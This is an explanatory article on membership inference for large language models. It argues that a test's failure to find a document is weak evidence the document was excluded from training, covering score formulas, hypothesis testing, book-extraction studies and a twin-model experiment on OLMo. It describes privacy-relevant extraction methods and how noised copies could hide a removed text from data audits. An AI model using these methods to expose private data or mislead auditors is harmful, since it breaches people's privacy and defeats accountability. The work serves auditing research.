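# Why statistical membership tests struggle to prove a document was excluded from training

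## Membership tests and claims that data was left out

Large language models learn to predict text from enormous collections of documents, called training data. The companies that build the leading models keep most of this data secret, but some say they removed hazardous material from it before training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's training text contains more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It mentions "safety filtering" and names only one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, but doesn't list the documents that were kept or removed. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering" in equally general terms. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives a little more detail about gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released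 for anyone to download. It reports that OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material built for its earlier model GPT-4o, and cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes those filters only as OpenAI's moderation tool and "safety classifiers".

Outsiders have little evidence about whether the large AI companies filter their training data. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, quotes Stella Biderman, executive director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, as saying, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." If an outsider has a list of documents that such a filter should have caught and can send text to the finished model, the obvious test is to look for traces of those documents in the model's behaviour.

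A *membership test* infers, from a model's behaviour on a document, whether the document is a *member*, meaning that the training data contained it, or a *non-member*. The literature mostly uses the term "membership inference attack", because the method grew up in privacy research. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that establishing that a sensitive medical dataset contains a particular person's record is already a breach of privacy. The attacker wants to show that something was in the data, and so does an author with a copyright complaint. A developer who says that it filtered out hazardous documents is instead claiming that something was not in the data, and a test built to find members does not prove this by finding none.

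### What the filter does

Developers can filter hazardous documents out of the data before pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and discarded those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless chemistry and biology. The most accurate classifier took too much compute to run over the whole collection, so the team used a smaller one that did nearly as well on test documents. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly flagged documents, was 0.94, against 0.96 for the most accurate classifier. However, a language model wrote those test documents, and real web pages may be harder to sort. Developers can also combine steps that need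 little compute with steps that need more, as EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* does with a list of blocked terms followed by a classifier.

No filter of this kind is perfect, so a developer can truthfully say "we filtered the data" even if some of the targeted documents remain. The *leaked share* is the fraction of the documents a filter was meant to remove that stayed in the training data. The developer's statement would be true whether the leaked share was 2% or 20%.

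### From probabilities to a score

A language model works through a text one token at a time. At each position it takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Write $\ell_t$ for the natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token which in fact stands at position $t$:

$$\ell_t = \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The natural logarithm of a probability of one half is −0.69, that of 1 in 100 is −4.61, and that of certainty is 0. A text that the model predicts well has log probabilities close to zero.

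Training raises these numbers. The training algorithm takes a batch of documents, computes the average of $-\ell_t$ over their tokens (the *loss*), and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower it. This makes the texts in the batch a little more probable, but part of the gain fades as later batches change the parameters again. Membership tests try to detect the gain that remains. They rely on the premise, which Carlini and colleagues take as their starting point, that examples with a lower loss are on average more likely to be members.

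Training on a document can have very little effect on the probability a model assigns to it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a model whose training data and recipe are public. They matched documents in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. In the 4,832 pairs where the added document was new to the model and was included once, its log-probability rose by an average of 0.0221 per token more than its partner's, or about 2% more probability on each token. Ordinary differences between texts affect log-probability far more. A model may assign high probability to a standard software licence without having trained on that copy, and low probability to a page of part numbers even after training on it.

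A *score* is a number that a test computes for a document, and most scores are attempts to cancel out how predictable the text is in itself. In the formulas below $T$ is the number of tokens, and a higher value points towards membership. The simplest score is the loss with its sign reversed, the average log-probability:

$$\text{loss score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t$$

The zlib ratio brings in an outside measure of predictability. Zlib is an ordinary file compressor, which shrinks repetitive text a great deal and dense text much less. With $Z$ for the length of the compressed text,

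$$\text{zlib ratio} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t$$

so that a repetitive document, which any model would find easy, gets less credit for its high probabilities.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed Min-K%, which ignores the easy tokens altogether. Their hypothesis is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words the model finds very improbable, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them. The score therefore averages only the lowest K% of the log-probabilities. With $S$ for the set of those positions,

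$$\text{Min-K\%} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \ell_t$$

Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the K% of tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. The Min-K% paper tests values of K from 10 to 50 on a held-out set and settles on 20, which Banaei and colleagues also use. Averaging only these tokens makes the score more sensitive to changes in their probability. Suppose a ten-token text has eight tokens with probability 0.5 and two with probability 0.01, and training doubles the probability of the two rare tokens but leaves the others unchanged. The loss score, which averages over all ten tokens, rises by 0.14, while Min-K% at K = 20 rises by 0.69. The drawback is that Min-K% then uses only a fifth of the text.

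A low probability can still mean different things in different places. After "her surname is", a model spreads its prediction over hundreds of names, and 1% for the right one is nothing odd; after "the United States of", 1% for the right word would be very odd indeed. Min-K%++, which *Gap-K%* (2026) sets out beside the original, corrects for this. It takes the mean $\mu_t$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the log-probability under the model's own prediction at each position, and rescales:

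$$\text{Min-K\%++} = \frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{t \in S'} \frac{\ell_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $S'$ holds the K% of positions at which the rescaled value is lowest.

All four scores use only the model under test. A *reference model*, a second model that did not train on the document, offers a more direct way to judge how predictable the text is. If $\ell_t^{\text{ref}}$ is its log-probability for the same token, then

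$$\text{reference ratio} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\ell_t - \ell_t^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The formula subtracts, but its name refers to a ratio because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. In theory, the test chooses between two possibilities, that the developer trained on the document or that it did not. Carlini and colleagues modeled both by training many "shadow" models, some with the example and some without, and checking which group's losses the tested model's loss more closely resembled. Nobody outside a large developer can do that for a large language model, because the training data are secret and the computing is too expensive. The ideal single reference would be the same model trained on the same data without the document, which no outside auditor has either.

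A common substitute is a smaller model from the same family. Shi and colleagues, for example, compared the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA with the 7-billion-parameter version. But the smaller model has usually trained on the same data. If that data included the document, both models learned from it, and the subtraction removes some of the trace the auditor wants to find.

### Counting a test's mistakes

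To classify documents by score, someone sets a threshold and calls every document above it a member. Researchers measure how often these classifications are wrong by running the test on documents whose membership status they know. Here are invented results for 100 members and 100 non-members, grouped into three bands by score.

| Score | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 5 |
| Middle | 40 | 45 |
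| Low | 30 | 50 |

With the threshold just below the high band, the test correctly flags 30 of the 100 members, a *true positive rate* of 30%, also called the test's *power*. It wrongly flags 5 of the 100 non-members, a *false positive rate* of 5%. The 70 members it misses are *false negatives*. Lowering the threshold to include the middle band raises the true positive rate to 70%, but also raises the false positive rate to 50%.

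The *AUC* summarizes a test's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The table contains 10,000 possible pairs of a member and a non-member. The member is in the higher band in 4,850 of them, and the two share a band in 3,450. Counting each shared band as half a win gives an AUC of 0.66.

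Carlini and colleagues distrust AUC as a summary of an attack's performance. They describe a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is barely better than chance, yet it completely breaches the privacy of the members it identifies. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. That is a sound rule for accusing a developer of using a document, but for someone checking an exclusion, the members the test misses matter more.

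The accuracy of the estimated false positive rate also depends on the non-members used to measure it. If they are easier or harder to predict than the suspect documents, the threshold will be wrong. Auditors therefore want *matched non-members*, which are documents known to be outside the training data that resemble the suspect documents in source, date, length, quality and difficulty.

### What an auditor can get out of the model

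Many commercial services return only generated text, so none of the formulas above applies directly. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates the probabilities by having the model continue a text repeatedly and counting the words that appear, with some allowance for words of similar meaning. The allowance matters because Min-K% depends on rare words, and a word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears on average once in 10,000 continuations. Even so, the method needs many queries for each document. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) instead measures how much of a document's wording reappears in the model's output, which doesn't require probabilities. In its tests on closed OpenAI models, newer ones such as GPT-4o were more resistant to this method.

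An auditor who has the probability of each token in a text can compute the loss score, the zlib ratio and Min-K% in one pass over the text. Min-K%++ also needs $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, which are averages over the whole vocabulary, so those probabilities alone are not enough. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) notes that many commercial services do not provide even token-level scores.

Open weights remove these limits. Anyone can download gpt-oss or Gemma 3, compute every score privately, inspect the model's activations and gradients, or train it further. But the weights do not come with the training data, so the auditor still has to infer what was in it.

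Papers use different names for these levels of access. Shi and colleagues describe access to token probabilities as "black-box", while *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) calls it "gray-box" and reserves "black-box" for access to text alone. A result under either label is hard to interpret without checking what the test received from the model.

### One document, a whole collection, or any part of it

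Did the training data contain this document? Did it contain this collection? Did it contain any part of this collection? An auditor can easily slide from one of these questions to another, and they call for different evidence. Tong, Sun and Nguyen (2026), in *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models*, give them a common form. Let $f(x) = 1$ if the training data contains a match for document $x$, and $f(x) = 0$ if it does not. For a collection $D$ the exposed share is

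$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} f(x)$$

An exposed share of 1 means that the developer trained on the whole collection, and any share above 0 means that it trained on at least some of it. A claim of complete removal is a claim that the share is exactly 0. For documents that a filter was meant to remove, the exposed share is the share that leaked into training.

A claim that a document was left out depends heavily on what counts as a match. Banaei and colleagues checked that their documents were new to the model by searching its training data for shared passages of at least 40 words, and they accept that this search may have missed shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps. A filter can likewise remove a hazardous document and leave a page that quotes half of it.

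Suppose an auditor holds 1,000 documents that a developer's filter should have removed. The developer says the filter worked and publishes nothing more. If the claim is true, all 1,000 are non-members, although some may be missing only because the developer never collected them. If 2% leaked through, 20 documents are members and 980 are not, and the auditor does not know which are which. Dataset inference, a test that pools the scores of a whole collection into one decision, works best when the developer used the whole collection or none of it. In a plain average over these 1,000 scores, 20 leaked documents produce about a fiftieth of the shift that full inclusion would. If the auditor sees no shift and reports that the documents were excluded when some had leaked, the report is a *false clearance*.

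## Why finding no trace does not show that a document was excluded

A false clearance usually begins with misreading what a membership test can show. Most of these tests follow the pattern of a statistical *hypothesis test*. The auditor states a *null hypothesis*, here "the developer did not train the model on document $x$", and works out which scores $x$ would tend to get if that were true. If the actual score would be very unusual under the null hypothesis, the auditor rejects it and concludes that the developer did train on $x$. Otherwise, the auditor does not reject the null hypothesis, but has not shown that it is true either.

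The *p-value* is the probability, assuming that the null hypothesis is true, of a score at least as high as the one the auditor observed. If 400 out of 1,000 matched non-members score at least as high as $x$, the p-value is about 0.4, and $x$ looks like an ordinary non-member. But the calculation compares $x$ only with non-members, so it doesn't show how members score. If training on a document barely changes its score, most members look like ordinary non-members too, and the auditor should expect p-values like 0.4 whether or not the developer trained on $x$.

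A low false positive rate does not limit how many members a test misses. An auditor could ignore the model, roll a hundred-sided die for each document and call the document a member if the die shows 100. This test has a false positive rate of 1%, which is as strict as many published evaluations. But it misses about 99% of the documents the developer trained on, so a negative result is no evidence that a document was excluded.

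Mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no effect is common outside machine learning too. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reminds biologists that a conventional p-value can count against a null hypothesis but never for it. According to *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a non-significant result may mean that there is no effect, that the study was too weak to detect a real one, or that the data are ambiguous. Researchers who want to treat it as evidence of absence have to show separately that their test could have found the effect. Some of the confusion comes from the word "accept". *Statistical significance and its critics* points out that Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of hypothesis testing, used "accept" as shorthand for "do not reject".

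### The coin flip

The claim "the developer did not train on $x$" is imprecise when nobody outside the company knows the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) ask whether it covers every possible training set that lacks $x$, however large, and whether it covers a training set that contains a near copy of $x$. They are concerned with authors and publishers who want to prove to a court that a developer used their work, and they make the claim precise by imagining that the developer flips a coin.

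The developer collects a dataset $D$ that contains $x$ and flips a coin. If the coin shows tails, it removes $x$ and trains on $D_0 = D \setminus \{x\}$. If the coin shows heads, it keeps $x$ and trains on $D_1 = D$. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained on $D_0$, and the alternative is that it trained on $D_1$. In practice, $x$ might be missing because a web crawler failed to collect it or because a filter removed it on purpose. A developer who says it filtered $x$ out is therefore claiming that the null hypothesis is true.

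The test computes a statistic $T(f, x)$ for the model $f$, such as one of the scores described earlier, and flags $x$ if the result falls in a rejection region $S$, such as everything above a threshold. Its two rates are

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f,x) \in S\right], \qquad \text{TPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_1)}\left[T(f,x) \in S\right]$$

$f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)$ means that $f$ is a model produced by training on $D_0$. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the documents, so each run gives a slightly different model. In these formulas, the document $x$ stays the same and the model varies. The false positive rate is the share of models trained without $x$ for which the test would wrongly flag $x$, so measuring it directly requires training many such models.

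Researchers can do this with small models, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it is impossible with a large commercial one, for the same reasons that outsiders cannot train shadow models. Nobody can then put an upper limit on the false positive rate, so the developer can always answer that the result is a false positive.

The usual shortcut is to keep the one available model and count how many known non-members the test flags. Even if those non-members closely resemble $x$, which texts published after the model's cutoff date often do not, this doesn't measure how often the test would flag $x$ across models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues give an invented example. Suppose a model trained without $x$ has a loss of 0 on $x$ half the time, by chance in training, and a loss of 1 otherwise, while its loss on every other non-member is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 has a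 false positive rate of 50% on $x$, but an auditor who estimates the rate from the other non-members gets zero.

### The same problem for exclusion

An auditor who is checking an exclusion has to worry about the opposite mistake. If the auditor clears every document that the test fails to flag, the chance of wrongly clearing $x$ is

$$1 - \text{TPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_1)}\left[T(f,x) \notin S\right]$$

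This formula needs the scores of models trained *with* $x$. An outsider cannot produce these for a commercial model, just as they cannot produce the scores of models trained without $x$. The shortcut also fails, because a test's success in finding other members does not show how often it would miss $x$. By this argument, exclusion is as hard to prove as inclusion. Changing the null hypothesis to "the developer trained on $x$" does not help, since the auditor then needs models trained with $x$ to set the threshold.

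Exclusion is harder to prove in practice, partly because "trained with $x$" can mean that the training data contains one copy of $x$ or fifty. Banaei and colleagues found that the average effect on a document's log-probability grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, so an auditor who wants to rule out any use of $x$ has to allow for the weakest case, a single copy. Models trained with the document are also scarce, even in research. Banaei and colleagues had a twin of their model that lacked the added documents, but they did not have the additional reference models, trained with each document, that the full form of the likelihood-ratio test requires.

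The other reason is that there is a way to limit the false positive rate without training any new models, and nothing comparable limits the rate of missed members. Suppose that a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article before putting it online. Later the publisher computes the model's loss on the true number and on the alternatives, and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the developer did not train on the article, the true number is just one of the many that the publisher could have drawn. For a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible numbers, Zhang and colleagues show that

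$$\Pr\left[\text{rank of the true number} \le k\right] \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

Under the null hypothesis, the publisher's number is no more likely than any other to rank in the top $k$, and at most $k$ numbers can rank there. If the publisher makes an accusation only when its number ranks in the top 1%, the false positive rate is therefore at most 1%, whatever the model and its training data. This guarantee requires the publisher to draw the number at random and nothing else in the training data to depend on it. A meaningless string hidden in a web page's code, known as a *canary*, should satisfy both conditions.

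The proof assumes that the developer did not train on the article. If the developer did, the canary's rank depends on how much training raised its probability, which may be hardly at all. A canary that ranks first among a billion alternatives is strong evidence that the developer used the article, but one in the middle of the ranking may mean either that a filter removed the article or that a single copy left too small a trace. Few of the hazardous papers already online are likely to contain canaries.

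### What one result does to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how much weight a result deserves. It is easiest to apply with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 50% probability is odds of 1, and an 80% probability is odds of 4. To take account of a test result, multiply the odds by the probability of that result for a member divided by its probability for a non-member:

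$$\text{odds after a positive} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}, \qquad \text{odds after a negative} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1 - \text{TPR}}{1 - \text{FPR}}$$

The figures below are original calculations unless a source is named. Banaei and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 3.8% and a false positive rate of 1% for documents included once, using a better reference model than any outside auditor has. At those rates, a positive result multiplies the odds that the document was included by 0.038/0.01, or 3.8, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.962/0.99, or 0.972. An auditor who starts with a 50% probability of inclusion therefore ends at 79% after a positive result and 49% after a negative one.

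| Probability of membership before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 89.7% |
| 50% | 79% | 49.3% |
| 5% | 17% | 4.9% |
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.19% |

Banaei and colleagues report the same 79%, 17% and 0.8% for positive results. The probabilities in the middle column are hardly enough for an accusation, especially in the bottom row, where more than 99 in 100 flagged documents would be non-members. But a positive result does change the auditor's estimate, while a negative result leaves it almost unchanged. This is easy to overlook when the starting probability is low. An auditor who trusts the developer's filter, and so thinks a given document has a 2% chance of having slipped through, will put the chance at 1.9% after a negative result. The chance is low because the auditor trusts the filter, and the test barely changed it.

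How good would the test have to be for one negative result to bring 50% down to 5%? The odds have to fall from 1 to 0.05/0.95, which is 1/19. With the false positive rate still at 1%,

$$\frac{1 - \text{TPR}}{0.99} = \frac{1}{19} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{TPR} \approx 0.948$$

The test would have to find about 95% of the documents the developer trained on, but it finds only 3.8%. Repeating it does not make up the difference. Reaching 5% would take 103 independent negative results on the same document, and the results would not be independent because the different scores all use the same log-probabilities from the same model.

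An auditor could object that a 1% false positive rate suits an accuser, and that someone checking an exclusion should flag documents more freely. Doing so helps somewhat. In the invented test with three score bands, a negative result lowers a 50% probability that a document was in the training data to 42% at the stricter threshold and 37.5% at the looser one. But the looser threshold also flags half of all excluded documents. At that false positive rate, lowering the probability to 5% would take a true positive rate of over 97%.

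### Trying to make the model reproduce the text

*Extraction* means getting a model to output a text from its training data. An auditor can prompt the model with the opening of a document and check whether it continues word for word. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a membership test that flags $x$ if any prompt in a set $\mathcal{P}$ makes the model output $x$. The false positive rate is roughly at most $|\mathcal{P}|/|\mathcal{U}|$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of plausible outputs, if a model that did not train on $x$ is about equally likely to produce any of them. The prompt "1 2 3 4" has only one likely continuation, so a model that outputs "5 6 7 8" need not have trained on that sequence. A newspaper paragraph could continue in very many ways, so a model that produces the published fifty words has almost certainly trained on them in some form.

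In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied this idea to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used for training. The researchers split each book into overlapping 100-token passages, starting a new one every ten characters, and calculated the probability that a model, given the first 50 tokens, would reproduce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

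False alarms were very rare. Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely copied passages from the one book the paper describes, such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. When the researchers tried Llama models on books published in 2025, after the training cutoff for Llama 3.1, only copyright notices and popular quotations came near the threshold. By contrast, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a few opening words.

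Failures were far more common, even though most of the models had trained on the books. The table gives the share of each of two books that each of three models would reproduce with a probability of at least 1% per passage. All three models trained on Books3, which contains both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
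| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

An auditor who took failed extraction as a sign of exclusion would have wrongly concluded that *Sandman Slim* was excluded from the training data of all three models and *Harry Potter* from Pythia's. Most of the 200 books gave results similar to those for *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what the models had memorized, because they deliberately set a high bar for successful extraction.

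Whether an auditor finds a trace also depends on prompt length and search method. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from 50-token prompts and nearly 80% from 800-token prompts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compares two ways of looking for verbatim passages of *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 70B. Generating the most likely next token at each step finds 7.2% of the passages, while calculating the probability of the true continuation finds 20.9%. An auditor who can see only generated text cannot use the second method.

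Commercial models vary just as widely. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the longest nearly verbatim passage of the same *Harry Potter* book that researchers extracted from each of four models. The passage was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 for Grok 3 and 821 for GPT-4.1. Even 821 words is overwhelming evidence of exposure to the text. But this range shows how much the outcome depends on the model and the procedure, and another model exposed to the book could easily have produced no passage at all.

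The false positive rate of extraction is close to zero, so by Bayes' rule a success multiplies the odds of membership by a very large number. A failure multiplies them by roughly one minus the true positive rate. If extraction worked for one in ten training documents, a failed attempt would lower a 50% probability of membership to 47%.

### What a success shows

Extraction is an outsider's best evidence of inclusion, but it shows only that the training data contained the words, not which document they came from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected the 50-token sequences that each model could complete exactly from the first half, deleted those sequences from the training data, and trained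 new models from scratch.

The new models could still complete up to about 40% of the deleted sequences. The deletion had removed only exact copies, so near copies remained, including template text that a genealogy website repeats for every surname. A harsher filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, reduced the figure to about 1% but also removed almost a third of all the training data. The sequences that the models could still complete were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had composed a distinctive passage by itself, although their models were small by current standards.

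They also showed that someone could exploit the gap. They fine-tuned models on many copies of a text of about 1,000 characters that was too recent for the original training data, replacing some of the tokens in each copy with random ones. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word when about half the tokens in each copy were random. A developer could do the same with a text it claimed to have removed, and a search of its training data for long matching passages would find nothing.

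Near copies distort statistical scores in the same way. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on news articles, many of which appear on several websites in slightly different versions. They set a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, using models whose fine-tuning data contained neither a given article nor any near copy of it. When they applied this threshold to models fine-tuned on near copies but not the article itself, the test wrongly classified the article as a member 99.7% of the time. Without near copies, a positive result multiplied the odds of membership by about 62, enough to raise a 50% probability to 98%. With near copies, it left the odds unchanged and so gave no evidence of membership. Fine-tuning on a small dataset usually leaves a stronger trace than pretraining, so the error may be smaller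 for an ordinary web page in a pretraining collection, but it would be in the same direction.

A model can also learn to assign a text a higher probability without training on near copies of it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, and that a developer had removed every excerpt of her books from the training data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the unused alternative "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles would remain.

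These findings matter a great deal in a copyright dispute, where the claim may concern a particular work from a particular source, but less to an auditor checking a hazard filter. If the filter removes a dangerous protocol but leaves a lightly edited copy on a mirror site, the model has still trained on the protocol. An auditor who asks whether any version of the text was in the training data can therefore count a positive result caused by that copy as a correct detection. But a negative result would then have to rule out every edited copy as well as the original file.

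## How often tests miss a document the model was trained on

Membership tests find very few of the documents a model trained on, so a negative result is weak evidence that a document was excluded. Part of the reason is that each document is a tiny fraction of the training data. OLMo 2 1B, the open one-billion-parameter model that Banaei and colleagues studied, trained on about 4 trillion tokens before the 50-billion-token stage that they re-ran. A 5,000-token paper is roughly one part in 800 million of those 4 trillion tokens. The training algorithm uses the paper in one or two batches and usually never returns to it. In the stage they re-ran, each batch held 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, and the algorithm updated the model's parameters once for the whole batch.

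Repeating a document in training would strengthen the trace it leaves in the model, but developers commonly delete duplicate pages before training, which tends to leave one copy of a text that appeared on many websites. Training on later batches then partly erases the trace, and what remains is small compared with the ordinary differences between documents.

### Why more training data makes a document harder to find

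Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) proved in *Dataset Inference* that, in a simple setting, the success of a membership test on a single example falls to chance as the training set grows. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, a few features that determine the label, and $D$ features of random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts the sign of the total. The *margin* is that total multiplied by the correct label, so a large margin means a confident correct answer.

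Training passes once over $m$ examples and adds a little of each example's noise to the weights. When the classifier later meets a training example again, the example's noise lines up with the copy of itself in the weights, and the margin is higher than for a new example by an average of $D\sigma^2$. But the weights also contain the noise of all the other examples, which overlaps with this one by chance. Those overlaps add a random amount to the margin, with a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2\sqrt{Dm}$. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between members and non-members is therefore

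$$\frac{D\sigma^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{Dm}} = \sqrt{\frac{D}{m}}$$

A training example's effect on the model stays the same size, while the randomness around it grows with every example added. In the paper's illustration, with 900 noise features and 50,000 training examples, the averages with and without the example differ by 0.13 standard deviations. A test with its threshold halfway between them would be right about 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper states 52.6%, although its printed formula gives about 53.8%. In either case, accuracy approaches 50% as more training examples are added.

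A linear classifier with two labels, trained in one pass over Gaussian noise, is very different from a language model. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2023) objects that, in the same linear setting, the high-dimensional noise the argument depends on makes the classifier inaccurate. The limit also holds $D$ fixed while $m$ grows, whereas developers usually build larger models when they have more data, so the theorem is better read as a claim about the ratio of $D$ to $m$.

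Other work also finds that membership becomes harder to detect as the training set grows. *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (2020) proves, for a wider range of models, that a model leaks less membership information as its training set grows. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports experiments with a test based on the simple loss score. On synthetic data, the test began to fail for the average example above a certain dataset size. On real web text, it became less accurate as the dataset grew while the model stayed the same size.

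### A model and its twin

Banaei and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology needed two versions of the same model, one trained with the added documents and one without. They had to train only the first, because the Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, publishes its models and the random seed that fixes the order of their training data. They started from the released checkpoint, a copy of the model saved just before the 50-billion-token stage, and trained it on the same chunks in the same order, except that they replaced 24,081 of the 12.2 million chunks with their own documents. The institute's released model from the same seed served as the version without the added documents.

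The 7,814 pairs of documents were mostly arXiv preprints, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. The documents in each pair came from the same source, had similar lengths, and were about equally hard for the model to predict before the stage began. A coin flip determined which one was inserted. The main results come from the 4,832 pairs whose documents were new to the model.

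For each document $d$, the team calculated a *gain*, the difference between the average log-probability per token under the treated model and under the twin:

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{treated}}(d) - L_{\text{twin}}(d)$$

The rise of 0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token given earlier is the average difference in gain between the inserted documents and their partners. The inserted document had the higher gain in 85.4% of pairs. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the team randomly reversed the signs of the differences 100,000 times, as if the coin flips had no effect, and never got an average as large as the real one.

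Training does leave a trace, but finding it in one particular document is much harder, because the difference between partners had a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than its average. Documents the team never inserted also changed in probability, by uneven amounts, partly because the model had trained on similar texts. A gain of 0.03 could therefore come from a member with an ordinary trace or from a non-member whose probability happened to shift.

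The table shows how well several scores separated members from non-members, using a single threshold for all document types. Random guessing would find 1% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

| Reference model | Score | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | Standardized ratio | 0.778 | 8.8% |
| Exact twin | Reference ratio | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Same recipe and data, different seed | Reference ratio | 0.745 | 3.7% |
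| Checkpoint from before the stage | Reference ratio | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| None | Min-K% | 0.527 | 1.3% |
| None | Loss score | 0.519 | 1.4% |

Even with the twin, the reference ratio finds only 0.19% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The second-best reference requires the developer's own data mixture. Scores that use only the tested model are the easiest for an auditor of a commercial model to compute, but they do little better than guessing.

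The standardized ratio gave the best detection rate at 1% false positives. It divides the reference ratio, written here as $\bar{d}$ because it is an average of differences between tokens' log-probabilities under the two models, by its estimated standard error:

$$\text{standardized ratio} = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences within the document, and $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of tokens, reduced because neighboring tokens tend to shift together. A document scores higher if nearly all its tokens became slightly more probable than if a few tokens changed a lot. Of the 427 members identified with this score, 399 were arXiv papers, because longer texts have smaller standard errors.

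Better tests may exist. Banaei and colleagues note that they did not try methods that use a model's gradients or activations, and that the twin sets no theoretical limit on what a test can find. Adding Min-K% to the reference ratio raised the AUC to 0.816 and the share of members found to 5.0%. But the experiment also favored the tests in some ways. Every inserted document began at the start of a chunk, where the researchers later began scoring it, while ordinary training documents often begin partway through one.

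### Short posts and long papers

An auditor who knows a document's type can set a separate threshold for each type, using non-members of that type. Detection rates then vary widely between types. With the twin as reference and a false positive rate of 1%, the reference ratio detected 52.0% of the StackExchange posts, 8.5% and 12.7% of the two groups of Wikipedia pages, and 5.5% of the arXiv papers.

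Training raised the probability of posts and papers by nearly the same amount, 0.0251 and 0.0232 nats per token. Posts are easier to detect because they are short and often formulaic, and those the model was not trained on have similar scores, so a small rise stands out. Scores for papers vary far more. The researchers caution that about 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, so some of that variation may be a side effect of the experiment.

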